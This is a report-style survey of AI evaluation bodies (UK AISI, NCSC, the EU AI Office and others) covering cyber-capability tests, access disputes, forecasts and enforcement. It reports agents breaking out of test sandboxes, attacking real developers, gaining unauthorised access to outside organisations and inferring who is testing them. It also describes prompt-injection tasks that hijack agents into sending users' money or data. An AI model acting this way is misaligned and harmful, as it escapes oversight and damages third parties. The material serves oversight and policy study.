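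That spring AISI had published a test of a related danger, whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run them. It reported that one sandboxed agent had worked out which organisation was running it. In July, however, the agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them, and none tried to break out. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of such access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

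The institute concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. It now requires a reason for each decision to give agents internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

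AISI stressed that nobody can buy the models in the form it tested. This is more reassuring about the public versions than about Mythos 5, because, according to iTnews, Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to invited partners without the filters built into its public model.

Anthropic at first said, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely. It also said it planned to study the records of AISI's test to learn about the model's alignment. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its own tests, telling Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic gave METR access to its records and staff for an investigation of those incidents.

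AISI has since tested for this behaviour in simulations, where no real project is at risk. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, with lessons for human oversight of such models.

The July test put people at risk without their consent, but it also gave the public its clearest evidence of what such an agent might do. Simulations can now provide much of that evidence without putting anyone at risk.

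### Access that others can withdraw

In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

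Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get these models for testing either.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days in which AISI had been without access. During that time, it still published its findings on one new American model, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September.

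Seventeen days is a long time for a tester whose main purpose is to find problems before release. If a company launches a model in the meantime, AISI can only report flaws that attackers can also look for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on privileged access. It has no legal power to demand a model, and only new legislation could give it that power.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. It has since responded by offering developers more cooperation. On 12 October it published which safety practices it thinks they most urgently need and how it would help develop them. Burnham has also asked companies to work with AISI and suggested that independent experts might work inside their laboratories. Both offers still depend on the companies' consent.

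A British law could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in the UK. It would give a developer a reason to refuse a request like the one in September, but it would also expose the company to conflicting demands from two governments, and the US government has more power over it. In June the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying two models to any foreigner. A developer facing such conflicting demands might delay its launch in Britain.

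Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They propose that it help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and work on ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. AISI could do most of this without access to unreleased models, but ministers would first have to widen its mandate.

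## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

The NCSC, AISI's partner in advising defenders on frontier models, has published three assessments of how AI will change cyber attacks. The first, from January 2024, covered the next two years. The second, from May 2025, runs to 2027, and the third, from November 2026, runs to 2028. The first two are old enough to compare with what has happened.

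### How analysts write an assessment

Analysts usually write an assessment to answer a question from a customer in government, but sometimes write one unasked to give early warning. They follow common standards from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office leads the profession across the British government. PHIA (2025) tells analysts to use every relevant source, separate evidence from assumption, and weigh rival hypotheses, especially when they forecast. Each judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a time frame, so that it can be proved wrong. Analysts should also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones and keep a fully referenced copy for audit.

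The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, sorts attackers into three groups by skill and resources. It estimates how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack over two years. On its scale, "uplift" is greater than "moderate uplift".

| Stage of the attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
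|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Writing malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

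The grid replaces one broad question with fifteen narrower ones, and readers can look up the attackers they worry about. One cell is inconsistent with the others because it gives a probability instead of an amount.

The analysts assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the two years. They warned that a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for zero-days (flaws that nobody has fixed yet). They advised keeping the assumption under review, but did not name any sign that would show it had failed. They gave a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor indicator, because attacks can also increase for other reasons, such as a war.

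In 2024 NCSC's analysts expected AI to help attackers mostly with deceiving people, but by May 2025 they expected the most important development to be in finding and exploiting flaws. The second assessment "builds on" the first but does not point out this change, although six weeks earlier PHIA had published its rule about explaining changes. Neither assessment has footnotes or names its reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell which judgements rest on secret intelligence and which on published research.

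### The probability yardstick

The analysts' probability terms come from a shared scale, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out as follows:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
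| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Two sentences from May 2025 show why readers still need the numbers.

In the first, NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. That phrase means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, which applies only if the condition holds. NCSC did not estimate how likely defences were to lag, so readers cannot calculate the overall chance. The figure also looks low, because NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and if defences stayed the same, systems would then be more vulnerable almost by definition. The analysts probably meant a large increase in vulnerability, but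 they did not say how large.

The NCSC judged it "unlikely", meaning a 25–35% chance, that anyone would develop advanced attacks automated from beginning to end in the period to 2027. That chance is too high for most companies to ignore, though a manager might read "unlikely" as permission to do so.

PHIA has a separate rating for analysts' confidence (high, moderate or low), based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. Neither assessment includes this rating. NCSC warned in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely", but that warning applies to every judgement in the document and does not show which ones are weakest.

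Press releases and news reports often omit or change NCSC's probability terms. In 2024 NCSC's analysts judged that AI would "likely" contribute to the threat from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In its press release, NCSC wrote that AI was "expected" to increase that threat. In November 2026 NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. In the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, NCSC described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years and gave no probability. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) uses "will likely", which would lower the chance from 80–90% to 55–75% on the yardstick.

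### Six judgements compared with events

| Judgement | Published | Probability given | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | January 2024 | At least 95% | Too vague to score |
| The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit flaws | May 2025 | 80–90% | Borne out |
| To 2027, AI will improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones | May 2025 | 80–90% | Borne out so far |
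| AI will further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | May 2025 | At least 95% | Still open |
| Somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | 25–35% | Still open |
| Skilled attackers will need to stay in the loop | May 2025 | None | Wrong |

NCSC gave no baseline for its judgement that AI would lead to more attacks with more impact, and no way to separate AI's effect from other causes. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. One year's totals do not show a trend, and the number of reports also depends on how many victims come forward. A company could do little with this judgement except ask for a bigger security budget. The grid was more useful because it showed the largest gain for novices in phishing, and the analysts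 warned that AI would remove the spelling mistakes that often give phishing away. A company could have responded in 2024 by no longer relying on staff to spot bad emails and by introducing logins that do not depend on a password.

**Finding and exploiting flaws.** Eleven months after the assessment, Anthropic announced the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By November 2026, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported these figures and added that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. NCSC therefore identified the right technology, but the clearest early effect was that defenders fixed more flaws.

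A software company that acted on this judgement in May 2025 would have had almost a year to prepare for a large increase in flaw reports. A ministry could have arranged to search its own networks for flaws as soon as models were good enough. The British government has since done this with Project DROMOS, which it planned as a four-week pilot and then extended to live systems. The project found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical.

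On 24 November 2026 NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are built for authorised security tests and use AI agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

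NCSC had also forecast in 2025 that criminals would turn to AI-enabled security testing tools and find ways around models' safeguards. This is roughly what happened, although many attackers could use cheap open models and had no safeguards to get around. NCSC supplied most of the evidence for its own forecast, which is a reason for caution. The practical advice was sound in any case, because a company that spent money on installing updates, finding forgotten access keys and taking unnecessary systems off the internet would have been better prepared than one that bought protection against exotic AI attacks. NCSC believes that such basic measures could prevent nearly every attack it has seen.

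NCSC's judgement that organisations will have less time to install fixes is the easiest to score, because anyone with good records can count the days between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation. In December 2026 NCSC advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". This advice reflects what NCSC expects, not measurements of what attackers do. A company could have responded to the judgement in 2025 by timing its own updates. If they took three weeks while attackers needed only days, the company already had a problem, regardless of how AI developed.

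Attackers came close to full automation within months of the NCSC's forecast. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, though people still made a few key decisions. A year later, AISI found that two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network on their own, even though AISI had planted no flaws in it. The better model cost a median of $168 per success, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. However, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more internal access than AISI intended.

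If by "development" NCSC meant the ability to carry out such an attack, the event it forecast has arguably happened. If it meant a real attack on a defended organisation, there is no clear public case yet. About three in ten events that the analysts call "unlikely" should happen, so even a clear case would not show that they had judged badly, and a fair test would need many such judgements.

After its forecast about automation, NCSC stated without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This is inconsistent with the forecast, which allows a 25–35% chance of attacks that need no human involvement. AISI's result also contradicts the statement, at least for undefended networks. So do events in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials.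 Martin (2026) mentions these cases in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack on a well-defended network may still need an expert.

This error matters for planning. If every serious attack needs a skilled person, the supply of skilled people limits the number of attacks. A hospital that relied on the unqualified statement could plan for only one serious intruder at a time. With the 25–35% figure, it would also rehearse for several attacks at once and decide who may disconnect systems overnight.

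### Timing, wording and short horizons

NCSC predicted the direction of change better than its speed, partly because the data came late. In November 2025 AISI still estimated that the length of cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the figure at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over the 32 months from May 2025 to the end of 2027, the slower rate gives 16-fold growth (2^(32/8)) and the faster rate about 110-fold (2^(32/4.7)). The faster estimate covers the period since late 2024, so the acceleration had probably begun before NCSC published its second assessment, but AISI had not yet measured it.

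The NCSC's public statements also changed quickly. In April 2026, soon after the Mythos announcement, its chief executive Richard Horne did not consider AI a national security threat at the time, because new models were only exposing more flaws, Radio Royal reported. In November he warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Both times, Horne gave almost the same explanation, that AI had not invented new attacks. The change was in the number of old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit.

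A horizon of about two years should have limited the damage from such surprises, but it was too long without an update in between. NCSC waited 18 months between its second and third assessments. In its blog post of 1 December 2026, it told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That would include its own assessment of May 2025, which still had up to a year to run, depending on whether "to 2027" meant the beginning or the end of that year. A company that based a three-year security plan on the assessment should have planned to check it again regularly, perhaps every six months, and after any major model release.

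Some of the newer wording will also be hard to score. In the December post, NCSC called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks. "Possible" is not on the yardstick, and a proportion could be 2% or 60%. NCSC's views on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more also need dates. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI would help attackers more, at least in the short term. Six weeks later, NCSC wrote in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Both could be right about different periods, but a ministry deciding how much to spend this year needs to know when those periods start and end.

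NCSC cannot order companies to follow its advice, but regulators can give that advice more force. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models, in line with their legal security duties, and said it expected them to follow relevant NCSC advice. NCSC also plans a £70 million centre to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and has £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. This spending followed NCSC's assessments, which support it, but there is no direct evidence that they caused it.

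In one of its newest forecasts, NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will "likely" match the cyber ability of the models that solved AISI's simulated network. This forecast is much easier to check because it gives a date and a probability, and AISI can test it by running open models on the same network. It may be too cautious. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to six months, and the later of the two successful models came out in November 2026, so an open model could match it by about May 2027. A company with an old internet-facing system that it cannot patch would do well to replace or disconnect it before then.

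## The EU AI Office and institutes built from existing agencies

The EU AI Office is itself a regulator, whereas NCSC needs one such as Ofcom to give its advice legal weight. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate and fine the companies that offer these models in Europe. France, Canada, Japan and Singapore chose a cheaper design without such powers and built their institutes mainly from existing agencies and laboratories.

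### What the AI Office can demand

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the risks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the enforcement powers in order of severity:

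| Article of the Act | What the Office can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on models | At any time |
| 92 | Test a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | If the information is insufficient, or after an alert from the scientific panel |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
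| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 3% fine would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company even at the first stage, for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

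When AISI lost access to new American models in September 2026, it had no power to demand access and could only wait. Under Article 92, the AI Office could have demanded access to any of those models that were on sale in the EU, though at the risk of a clash with the US government. Before August, the EU also relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

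The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use the Office's legal powers only when talks are not enough.

Outside experts can push the Office to go further. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk or may meet the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert is sufficient reason for the Office to evaluate the model, but does not oblige it to act. This makes the panel useful if officials are reluctant to confront a company. The panel first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting.

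### A small staff for a large mandate

The Office had 145 staff in six teams when its powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 38 of them worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strict enforcement, estimated that only about 35 people were working on enforcement. Touzet wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to AI safety, the AI safety team would have 76 people. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

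A regulator needs fewer testers than a standards centre if it can make companies do the testing and hand over the results. But someone still has to judge whether the results are sound, and CAISI's experience with DeepSeek's figures suggests that this requires independent tests.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies by 1 September, as a step before any formal investigation.

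Its most closely watched requests concern accidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office thought the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November it sent further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

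The Act may not apply to models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If a developer's duties began only when a model went on sale, the Office would have no authority over the testing period, when these accidents happen. The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

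So far the Commission has announced only the first stage of the sequence, requests and further questions. In an open letter in November, several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to move to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Their best argument was that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check. But four months without a fine is not unusual. Christoph points out that early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

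The Office also had only a draft procedure for imposing fines in October. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Politics may also slow enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

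### How legal duties become technical standards

Many duties in the AI Act are too general to test. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts job applications, must make it suitably accurate, robust and secure, but its engineers need to know which tests to run and what results are good enough. The Commission therefore asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. Committees of experts from companies, national standards bodies and other groups draft the text. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove compliance another way.

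The standards were not ready in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, until standards and the means of checking compliance were available. The final dates are 2 December 2027 for separate AI systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that are already regulated, according to 高's 2026 report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. National governments are late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their contact point for supervision.

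The postponement does not affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. For these models, the Commission uses a code of practice in place of a finished standard. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has said that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The code let enforcement begin on time, but officials still have to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough, and they have fewer agreed methods to rely on than product inspectors do.

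### France, Canada, Japan and Singapore

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, leads it. Its four members are LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; the cybersecurity agency ANSSI; the computer science institute Inria; and PEReN, a government unit that analyses online platforms (LNE, 2025). LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years. INESIA could therefore start with experienced testers, whereas AISI had to recruit its first researchers. But the staff and money stay with the four organisations, which also have other work, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much France spends on testing frontier models.

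In 2026, INESIA published a short guide to evaluating AI with limited resources. It advises testers to ask first who will use a result and what finding would change that person's decision, then to run tests that need few resources and test further only if these find something. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this guide along with a Canadian and a Singaporean one. The advice is sensible for a small institute, though the initial tests can miss an ability that appears only with better tools or more computation.

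Canada placed its AI Safety Institute in the federal innovation department and runs much of the institute's research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. At its launch in 2024, the government gave the institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, which is less than the US CAISI's regular allocation. The Canadian guide recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. The guide could help institutes compare results, but no developer or institute has to follow it.

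Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. Its clearest product is a test of how well models' safeguards work in different languages, which it led with Singapore and the UK in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presents the test as a contribution to shared methods. The test was not meant to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

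Singapore based its institute at Nanyang Technological University, in a centre that already worked on trustworthy technology. The institute runs its tests with Moonshot, Singapore's own evaluation software. In its guide, the institute argues for testing whole AI systems, including their tools and the setting in which people use them, because a model that is safe on its own may fail once a company connects it to customer records. These tests are more realistic but harder to reuse, since each company connects a model differently.

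### What the international network is for

These four institutes and the AI Office belong to the international network of AI institutes, along with Australia, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The members now focus more on measuring AI and less on safety as a common cause. That shift probably made it easier for the US to stay after it dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

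In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and record what happened. It builds on NIST's guidance on benchmarks. The members want to write about agents next.

### The third joint test

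The network has published three joint tests. The third and largest, from July 2025, covered AI agents. All nine members other than the US took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber attacks.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. For the first part, the testers assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others tested resistance to hijacking, with hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group was risky but not malicious, such as a request to post a list of messages, one of which included a password. The tools only simulated these actions, so no agent could do real damage.

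Singapore ran two models, one closed and one open-weight, through the tasks. Two further models judged each agent's reasoning and actions, and native speakers then checked the verdicts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main results:

- In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of tasks, only slightly more than in other languages.
- In its best language, the closed model passed about 57% of tasks and the open one about 35%. In an earlier test that used conversations, the best rates were about 99%.
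- The judge models disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient.

The low pass rates overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools in a risky one. The model judges and the human checkers may disagree more than the figures indicate, because the checkers could see the models' verdicts and may have been influenced by them. An institute that used a model to mark its tests to save staff would therefore have to accept mistakes in roughly a quarter of cases, at least with the models of 2025.

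For the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the AI Office first ran the same two benchmarks on two open models to check that their set-ups matched, then divided up the variations. Doubling the computation allowed for each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), produced almost no more successes, but AISI later found that more computation did help stronger models. Faults in the test computers also affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, which may have made the models look weaker than they were.

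### Does sharing the work save staff?

The network saved some work. Singapore would have struggled to find its own experts in Farsi, Korean and Kiswahili, and three institutes could try more variations of the cyber tests than one could. France and Kenya also contributed tasks. Kenya wrote ten on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, risks that the lead institutes might have overlooked.

But the sharing did not give every member the capacity to test models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the published record of all three exercises to see who designed the tests and who ran them. The lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, and Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office also ran tests in at least one. There is no record that Canada or Kenya did. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. The judge models were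 least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part does not alone make an institute able to evaluate AI independently. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Their evidence comes from documents, so they would have missed any tests that weren't recorded. Canada may also have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis. Specialising is efficient as long as the lead institutes remain willing and able to run the tests. If AISI lost access to new models again, a member that had only annotated results could not take over.

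Sharing the work also left nobody responsible for acting on the results. The network did not name the models it tested. That suited an exercise about methods, but it meant a ministry choosing an agent for its staff could not use the results to avoid the one that failed more often. The AI Office now has the power to make a developer fix such a weakness in a model sold in Europe. To use that power, it would have to identify the model and defend its own evidence, so it needs testers in Brussels even if other institutes help design the test.

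## Proposals for an early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities

In 2024 no US agency had the job of collecting testers' findings about dangerous AI capabilities and passing them on to people who could prepare for the danger. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, researchers at the think tank IAPS, asked Congress to create an office to do this. The Federation of American Scientists published the memo. Many of the details come from a longer report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024).

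A "dual-use" capability here is one that could seriously threaten security or public health but may also help defenders. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The proposed method is based on the private reporting of software flaws.

### One report from discovery to disclosure

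Suppose a company tests a model partway through training and finds that it can break into simulated control systems for a power grid without human help. The authors call this company a "finder". Government testers, contracted evaluators, outside researchers and worried employees can also be finders. The company would have to report to a coordinating office in the government if it had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Other finders could report voluntarily.

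In its report, the company names the model, gives the results of all its dual-use tests and describes current and planned safeguards. It also states how much computing power it used, on which chips and where. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing model. A leak could still do harm, since a spy could learn from the report which model is worth stealing and in which data centre it was trained.

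The coordinating office first checks that the company has put the result in the right category, such as cyber or biology, and then decides how urgent the report is. Under the proposal, NIST, developers and security researchers would agree on a scale for this, modelled on one that CISA uses for software flaws. CISA's scale assigns each flaw one of four actions rather than a score out of ten. In order of increasing urgency, the actions are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. For an AI capability, staff might rate the possible harm to the public and the ease of misuse as low, medium or high. The power grid finding would probably be high on both and lead to "Act". But the longer report acknowledges that one official may take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more, so the scale would need at least rough numbers.

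The office sends the report to a working group on cyber threats, which CISA would lead. CISA verifies the result using testing capacity that, under the proposal, Congress would fund at what is now CAISI. If the finding proves as serious as it first appeared, CISA alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and restricts its use. CISA then arranges for the company and infrastructure operators to search their systems with the model and fix what they find. In the longer report's version of this scenario, a hostile country builds a similar model a year later and achieves very little with it.

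In a second scenario, academics discover that an AI design tool can produce workable designs for viruses. This finding is harder to check because a military laboratory has to test the designs experimentally. The health or defence department leads the response. Other developers might have a similar tool within six to twelve months, and defenders use that time to improve the screening of DNA orders and to work on vaccines.

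The memo sets no date for telling the public. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible before anyone discloses or leaks the finding. This is reasonable for the first weeks, but without a deadline a slow agency or an embarrassed company could keep a finding secret indefinitely. A fixed deadline like those for software flaws would not work well either, because no patch can remove a biological capability from a model that people have already downloaded. It would probably be better to publish a general description once defenders have acted, or once freely available models can do the same thing.

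The Mythos case was close to the first scenario, except that Anthropic itself chose who got the model and did not initially include CISA. A coordinating office could have told CISA about the model earlier but could not have given it access, because the proposed duty covers only information about a model.

### Too many reports, or none

The authors estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year, $6 million of it for staff, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They expect most early reports to come from five to ten companies that each test for several capabilities about once a quarter. Across the proposal's six risk areas, that would be 120 to 240 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle more than one a week, which seems manageable only if most are routine.

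The number of reports could be much higher if the law does not clearly define "dangerous capability". Companies would then report trivial results to protect themselves from penalties, and members of the public could add many more reports. The longer report suggests a standard form, and electronic signatures for trusted finders, whose reports would go to the front of the queue, but an unknown researcher with an important finding would then wait longer.

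CISA has since faced this problem with software flaws. In September 2026, amid an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports", it ended its weekly list of new flaws to focus on setting priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). An office of 15 would be even less able than CISA to usefully pass on everything it receives.

A period without reports might not be reassuring either. The authors compare their system to a fire alarm, which suits sudden jumps in ability, but several experts they consulted worried that small improvements could add up without any single one being worth a report. AISI's figures on cyber tasks show this kind of steady growth. The authors would move to continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger, and the 2026 results probably meet that condition for cyber attacks.

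The memo's computing threshold spares small companies, but it could also miss a biological design tool like the one in the second scenario, which may need far less computation than a large language model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI addressed this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of the memo's threshold. Congress also could not easily enforce a reporting duty on a developer in China. CAISI learned what Kimi K3 could do by testing it, so government testers would usually have to find dangerous capabilities in foreign models themselves.

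### Why the export-control bureau?

The memo proposes putting the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. BIS was already receiving test results from developers under Biden's order. It also knew the chip industry and the companies that rent out computing power.

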